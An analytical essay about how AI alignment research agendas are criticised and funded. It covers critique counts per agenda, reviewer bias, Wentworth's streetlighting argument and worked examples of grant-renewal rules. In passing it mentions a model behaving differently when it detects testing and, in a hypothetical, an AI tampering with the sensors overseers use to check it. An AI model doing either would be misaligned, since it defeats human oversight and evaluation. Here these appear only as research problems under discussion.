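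The table sorts the critiques mainly by their titles. Those under "validity" question whether a method or measurement does what people claim. Those under "relevance or tractability" question whether an approach can succeed, or whether it would make AI safe if it did. These two objections share a category because a title rarely separates them. Many items are only a surname or have a title that does not reveal the objection. These are under "unclear", except for Dickson's critique of provable safety, whose argument is familiar by now. The "learning-theoretic agenda" is Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents.

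| Agenda | Estimated staff | Critiques | Validity | Relevance or tractability | Unclear | Critiques per 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and similar methods | More than 500 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Under 1.6 |
| Reverse engineering neural networks | 100–200 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 4–8 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5–10 |
| Evaluations (12 entries) | More than 100 on capability tests alone | 16 | 12 | 1 | 3 | Not comparable |
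| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4–40 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 40–400 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20–100 |
| Agent foundations | No estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not comparable |

Shard theory has no entry. The four mainstream rows have 37 critiques and the others have 10, which fits the view that mainstream work gets plenty of criticism, but large agendas attract more critics because more people read their papers and try to build on them. Natural abstractions has at least five times as many critiques per staff member as reverse engineering. This comparison is also unfair, because a critic who thinks an idea is wrong usually writes one essay about it, however many people are working on it.

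Three-quarters of the critiques of evaluations are about validity, for example whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. Most critiques of reverse engineering ask whether it can ever do what its supporters hope, so interpretability has also faced the kind of question that theorists complain about. Arb Research lists all ten critiques of heterodox work only by their authors' names, so a reader would have to follow the links to find out whether theorists mostly face demands for relevance.

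The list is patchy. Arb Research found critiques through links between LessWrong posts, academic citations and manual searches, mostly left out arguments on social networks, and warned that its coverage was probably "severely lacking". The count of zero for agent foundations is wrong, because Arb Research lists Altair's essay among that agenda's outputs and the top comment under the essay is a long critique of the field. One of the eight critiques of reverse engineering is a piece by Potts answering sceptics of interpretability. A researcher also complained that an early version of the review included a critique of his organisation's work that did not seem to exist, with a placeholder instead of a web address. That entry is no longer on the list.

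### Leniency towards one's own style of work

Soares and Aschenbrenner both think most of the field is not working on the central problem, and both support interpretability without expecting it to be enough. But each is most forgiving of the style of research he already believes in. Soares thinks people who just keep training an AI and hope that clever adjustments will work are walking "directly into the razor blades", while Aschenbrenner sees something close to this approach as the best plan available.

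Even so, researchers don't necessarily go easy on their own field. Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote some of the harshest critiques of interpretability on Arb Research's list. In the medical grant competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Soares was hard on his own side too. He expected its research to take a century and said he had worked on the problem for a few years and failed.

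These critics tend not to question the premise of their own line of research. Nanda's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but still wants to learn from experiments on real models. Soares doubts that theorists will finish in time but still thinks that people need a better understanding of minds. This could be bias, but it would also happen if everyone were impartial, because people usually choose a line of research after accepting its premise. Ngo's move towards agent foundations does not show whether critics are biased, because his opinion of the field and his own research changed together.

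Even so, it can put a minority style at a disadvantage. Suppose each reviewer gives a 90% chance to the premise behind their own style of work and a 30% chance to the premise behind the other, and thinks any given project has a 40% chance of success if its premise is right. Each reviewer will then give a project in their own style a 36% chance overall, and one in the other style 12%. On a panel of eight experimenters and two theorists, the average estimate will be about 31% for an experimental project and 17% for a theoretical one. If success is equally valuable in both cases and the panel requires at least a 20% chance, it will fund only the experimental project, even though the theorists favor their own style just as much as the experimenters do.

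The choice of reviewers can therefore matter as much as the standard they apply, as it may have in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI.

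## How renewal rules and career pressure affect slow research

A funder can choose a balanced panel, apply the same rule to everyone, and still fund very little slow research. Some alignment researchers live on grants that last six months or a year, and have to show some results before they can get more money. How soon a project produces results can then matter as much as how good the results are.

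### Wentworth's selection argument

John Wentworth made this argument in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished similar computer science degrees and each have a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when nobody can check its answers. After a few months she understands much better why the problem is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other. He gets small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

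Wentworth does not think Bob has done anything to solve a problem that matters. But Bob's output is easy to see, while its effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people who remain will be working on easy problems. This can happen without anyone being biased against Alice, and her decision to leave is sensible. Wentworth also notes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, since his model only explains why people would work on them whether or not they are.

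Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. In his hypothetical example, a chief executive named Sam wants to win the race to AGI but also needs a safety strategy, so he meets two prominent thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul's views could, on a loose reading, justify racing, and the company adopts them. The names appear to refer to Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. If Wentworth is right, agendas compete partly on how well they suit an employer's plans.

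His third explanation is psychological. Carol is also studying how to get an AI to report what it knows, and notices that the AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the choice, for example by reasoning that the easier work will be useful at the margin or will help align an AI that can do the rest.

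This is the weakest part of the essay. Wentworth says people who flinch from a hard problem will always find another rationalisation if someone argues them out of the first. A researcher with a good reason for choosing an easier problem therefore cannot prove it to him. The story about Alice and Bob is more useful because it does not depend on anyone's private thoughts.

### A worked example of renewal

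Suppose 100 researchers start work on a hard problem and another 100 on an easier one. Each researcher's chance of producing something visible in any given year is 40% on the hard problem and 80% on the easier one, independent of other years. The table shows how many would still have funding after three years under two renewal rules.

| Renewal rule | Hard problem | Easier problem |
|---|---|---|
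| Some output every year | 6 | 51 |
| At least one output in three years | 78 | 99 |

Under the first rule, a researcher must succeed three years in a row to keep their funding. The chance of that is 0.4³, or 6.4%, on the hard problem and 0.8³, or 51.2%, on the easier one. Under the second rule, researchers lose funding only if all three years are empty, so the chance of keeping it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%, on the hard problem and 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, on the easier one. The groups start out equal, but the annual rule leaves the easier problem with eight times as many researchers, on average, as the hard one. If the funder demanded output every six months and the chance of success in each period stayed the same, about three people would remain on the easier problem and probably nobody on the hard one.

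Whether this outcome is bad depends on what the results are worth. If results on the two problems are equally valuable, people on the easier problem produce twice as much value for the same money, and the funder is right to prefer them. But if a result on the hard problem is worth three times as much, each person working on it produces an expected 1.2 units of value a year, compared with 0.8 for the others. The annual rule then removes most of the more valuable group. Keeping the rule would be a double standard if the funder knew this, because it would be demanding more expected value from the hard problem, but would only be an equal rule with unequal effects if the funder didn't know which results were worth more.

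The more patient rule also keeps more researchers who are poorly suited to the problem. Suppose that 50 of the people on the hard problem are well suited to it and have a 60% chance of output each year, while the other 50 have only a 20% chance. After three years, the annual rule would leave about 11 of the first group and almost none of the second. The more patient rule would keep 47 of the first group, but also 24 of the second. A funder who can't tell in advance who is well suited has to choose between losing most of the well-suited researchers and paying for many poorly suited ones.

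A commenter under Wentworth's essay pointed out that Darwin and Einstein both went years without publishable results on their main questions. Another, who had no solution to offer, agreed that such work may be important but said that if nobody can recognise good work for years, it is hard to decide whom to fund or to persuade others to pay.

Funders could partly remedy this by counting informative failures as results. Alice learned why her problem was hard, and a written account of what she tried could save the next person several months. Another commenter wanted more researchers to publish such accounts, because people currently hear about the successes and then crowd into the same areas. Suppose that researchers on the hard problem in the example have a 40% chance of a positive result each year and a further 35% chance of an informative failure. If the funder accepts both, 42 of them will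 keep their funding under the annual rule instead of 6. But uninformative failures are much easier to write up than informative ones, so somebody would still have to tell them apart.

Someone else suggested asking forecasters how much MIRI would like a piece of research in five years. A funder who trusted MIRI could then support work with a high forecast before it had produced anything. This would help with the delay, but it would also make one organisation's taste the standard for everybody, and a funder who doubted MIRI would have little use for the forecasts.

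### Whether the easy problems are the wrong ones

Wentworth opens with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. One commenter had always sympathised with the drunk, since he at least has a chance of finding the keys if they are under the light. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the light, where a search would find them 90% of the time. There is an 80% chance that they are in the park, where a search in the dark would find them only 5% of the time. Looking under the light then has an 18% chance of success, compared with 4% for the park, so the drunk is quite reasonable.

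If one person is already searching under the light, a second should search the park. Under the light, the second person would find only what the first missed, which adds 1.8 percentage points, whereas searching the park adds 4. The argument for working on tractable problems is therefore strongest when few people are working on them, and interpretability and evaluations passed that stage some time ago. This is a reason to want more theorists, but not to think that people working on tractable problems are fooling themselves.

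The AI researcher Yann LeCun made another defence of tractable work in a 2017 post on machine learning, which a commenter reproduced. He argued that inventions have usually come before the theories that explain them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. These are good examples, but the builder of a steam engine could see whether it ran. A researcher who makes a chatbot behave better can see that the method worked on the chatbot, but not whether it will work on a much more powerful system.

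Leo Gao, who was sympathetic to the complaint about streetlighting, objected that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people make progress anyway. Wentworth agreed, but said the problem in alignment was that the poor work was also the most popular. Gao replied that this had been true of AI itself. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws when it came out, although it showed how predictably language models improve with size. The researchers who mattered were unpopular and succeeded regardless. But they needed someone to pay for very expensive experiments in the meantime, so the history also supports having funders who disagree with one another.

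Gao also asked about interpretability, the agenda that theorists most often say is judged too leniently. Wentworth largely exempted it from his complaint. He said he did not usually count it among the streetlit work, because its culture was much closer to what he wanted from the field. He still thought most of it was poor, but said that if there were about ten times as much time left as he expected, he would consider the field plausibly on track to solve the core problems.

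A more basic objection is that Wentworth assumes his conclusion. He says at the start that he takes it as given that most researchers are streetlighting, and that he isn't trying to convince anyone who disagrees. For the argument, he refers readers to his own earlier series and to a survey of alignment plans in which Soares counted Wentworth's theory among the few worth betting on.

A commenter who knew many people at METR and similar organisations thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the big problem. The commenter asked why Wentworth could not just convince these researchers otherwise. He replied that when he explains why someone's research is insufficient, they usually accept the point but say the work is still a useful part of some larger solution. He thinks it is difficult to make a part fit a solution nobody has designed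 yet, and that these researchers have not done the work to show that theirs will fit. His demand for relevance is fair, but a theorem about ideal agents also has to fit a solution that nobody has designed.

Theorists have not agreed on what the core problems are, either. Another commenter observed that the lists of hard problems Wentworth relies on all differ, and that Christiano once wrote up 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. If most of these views are wrong, a researcher who refuses to give up may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a hopeless approach. The commenter guessed that this has done as much damage as streetlighting. Under the more patient renewal rule, the funder would keep funding some of these researchers.

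Wentworth proposed recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and letting them form a mostly separate community. He blamed the shortage of such people on university effective altruism clubs, which he thought had been attracting ordinary science undergraduates. A representative of MATS, a programme that gives newcomers a mentor and a research project, said its figures did not support this. Only about a fifth of its recent participants had been undergraduates, and student groups ranked sixth among its sources of applicants. The selection argument does not depend on Wentworth's claim about the clubs, because a short grant puts the same pressure on a physicist as on an undergraduate.

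LessWrong users reviewed the essay about a year later, when they were judging the best posts of 2024. One scored it −4, calling it unhelpful overall but not all bad. This reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was correct prioritisation, and that expecting most alignment work to be good set "a very high standard" compared with other fields. On this view, the mainstream agendas are the ones held to a harder standard. The same reviewer accepted that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. Another reviewer scored the essay +4 and found its description of streetlighting insightful, but disagreed that researchers must always confront the central problem directly. They thought people with well-developed taste could do great work by following their curiosity, which is also the usual defence of basic science.

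### An objection from a fellow theorist

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised as one of the few places where research was going in the right direction. He was flattered, but called blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly. He thought sparse autoencoders were exciting, debate was vitally important, and frightening demonstrations of AI behaviour probably influenced policy more than long conceptual essays. He believed theory was neglected and might be crucial, and worried that antagonising everyone else would make it harder to win support for agent foundations.

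He also wrote a parody of the story about Sam, in which a researcher called John has to choose between careful engagement and provocative dismissal. John finds that careful engagement would require him to understand what other people are doing, and he makes provocative dismissal his official blogging strategy.

UK AISI's later priorities support Gietelink Oldenziel on at least one point. Wentworth uses debate, Bob's subject, as an example of an easy problem that attracts funders, but in 2025 UK AISI listed it among the areas it considered underrated. Theorists and funders evidently disagree about which problems are under the streetlight.

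Gietelink Oldenziel approvingly quoted Adam Shai, a researcher who also disagrees with many aspects of the mainstream approach. Shai thinks dissenters should show that they are right or, ideally, do the work better themselves. He likes the mainstream approach because it "actually does stuff", and he considers concrete experiments one of the main ways researchers find out that they are deceiving themselves.

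This openly places a heavier burden on heterodox research, and a theorist is asking for it. Shai's reason is sound, but it applies to everybody. Mainstream researchers who believe that results on current models will carry over to dangerous ones can also deceive themselves, and having many colleagues who agree is not much of a check. In the same discussion, a defender of theory replied that what matters is where an extra researcher would add most. They agreed that mainstream research was valuable but expected an extra person to achieve more in theory because it was far more neglected.

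### What researchers say about their own careers

Steven Byrnes's case shows that a slow, unpopular agenda can survive. He is a physicist who began working on AGI safety as a hobby, then received a grant to work on it full-time for a year. He thanked Beth Barnes and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a random draw decides which of them allocates the whole sum. One person could therefore fund Byrnes without persuading a committee.

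Byrnes is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute. Astera's *Program Update* says that philanthropists are well placed to support work that is risky, takes a long time or involves unpopular ideas, because public funders and private markets often neglect it. That makes Astera close to the funder Wentworth's Alice needed. But Astera also has its own reasons to be interested in brains, since it has committed more than $1 billion to building AGI with brain-inspired designs. Byrnes opposes building such systems, so Astera's support for him doesn't show that it accepts his whole argument.

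In most years, Byrnes publishes a review of his work and his plans for the next year. The 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* explains how he expects his main project, working out how human social instincts operate, to make AI safer. That explanation opens with a warning against succeeding at something that does not matter. He is asking himself the question that funders ask. But in the 2025 edition he writes that the main danger he is trying to address has not changed since 2019.

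His progress was very uneven. In 2024, after years of preparation, he made what he considered huge progress on how drives such as compassion might work in the brain. He then judged that more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns, and began trying to apply what he knew to aligning an AI. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he compares the alignment work to wading through mud up to his waist. He found neuroscience much easier and more immediately satisfying. If his funding had depended on visible results every year, the safe choice would have been to stay with neuroscience, even though he thought the alignment problem mattered more. Unlike Carol in Wentworth's essay, he chose the harder problem.

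Wentworth's funding also fits his model rather badly. The Long-Term Future Fund's December 2021 grants report describes $50,000 for six months of general research by Wentworth. His earlier work, which the fund had also supported, had consistently impressed the grantmaker, who was happy for this grant to be more open-ended. The fund passed the proposal to a private donor because it was unsure whether such general work was within its remit. So a theorist's funding was renewed on looser terms, although he already had a track record.

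The cases of Byrnes and Wentworth show that funders have sometimes been patient, but not how often, because researchers who lost their funding early are less likely to have years of work to review. One person who dropped out of view left a comment under Wentworth's essay. They had spent months at a time on the hard version of the problem, alone and without funding, and had burned out each time. They felt that funders had failed them, but admitted that grifters could easily exploit a more relaxed system. Their account closely matches Alice's story. We cannot tell from it whether they would have solved anything with more money, and a funder could not have known either.

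Short grants also put pressure on people who publish regularly. A junior researcher wrote that nearly everyone at that stage has an incentive to "paper grind" for longer than they should. The researcher thought one good paper was well worth writing, because it showed that a person could do the work and made later applications easier, but would rather have spent more time learning after that. They had stopped paper grinding over the previous six months and were much happier, but said they would have stopped sooner if short-term grants had not required visible progress. This is evidence that renewal rules change what people work on, and the researcher did not present the problem as limited to theorists.

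A physics doctoral student who wanted to help with alignment had a similar worry before starting. The only route they knew was to apply to MATS, and they feared it would lead them into streetlight research. Some readers told them MATS would expose them to many ideas and they could change direction later. Another thought the programme would use up the energy they needed for original work and leave them chasing the next grant. Someone from MATS defended its mentoring but agreed on the last point, and wanted some newcomers to have one or two years of unconditional funding without a six-month deadline.

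When Alex Turner explained why he had given up writing about shard theory, he described trouble with the ideas and their reception, not a refused renewal. His case suggests that a researcher may abandon slow theoretical work because of colleagues' responses, even if a funder is willing to wait.

Mainstream and academic researchers have also complained about their reception. Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to learn what a person wants while helping them. In a discussion of how LessWrong treats outside academics, he said its alignment community seemed "intentionally designed" to put obstacles in the way of people who differed from it, and gave his own research as an example. Potts had described similar scepticism about interpretability. These researchers also felt they had to justify themselves, but hostility on a forum threatens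 a professor's work much less than the work of someone who depends on the forum's readers for grants.

### MIRI's withdrawal

By the time Wentworth wrote his essay, MIRI had ended its agent foundations team. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about whether the agenda could succeed in time, not about whether its problems were worth solving.

Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist whom MIRI had supported in the past, thought MIRI's pessimism had damaged the whole agent foundations approach. She believes any serious attempt at alignment needs the broad goals of agent foundations, but when MIRI effectively declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. She also thought MIRI's extreme pessimism put people off because anyone who believes they are doomed if MIRI is right may as well assume it is wrong.

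MIRI's closure of its agent foundations team is weaker evidence against the agenda than it may seem. Suppose there was a 90% chance that MIRI would close the team if the agenda could not succeed, and an 80% chance if it could, because MIRI expected to run out of time either way. A funder who had given the agenda a 10% chance of success should then lower that estimate to about 9%. A funder who already shared MIRI's view of the deadline should have taken the deadline into account before the team closed.

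MIRI was also pessimistic about nearly every other agenda, as Soares's survey had shown. Someone who trusts MIRI's judgement should therefore lower their estimate for mainstream agendas too. Citing that judgement only against agent foundations is an isolated demand for rigor, because it counts MIRI's doubts about its own work but not its doubts about other people's.

Kosoy thought MIRI had been hurt by its own failings as well as by other people's conclusions. She said it had made important progress but had also been something of an echo chamber, engaged too little with earlier research out of hubris, and organised itself poorly. If she is right, the agenda's thin record is partly due to how one organisation ran it. That should make funders more willing to support other people with the same broad goals, though they could reasonably ask what those people plan to do differently.
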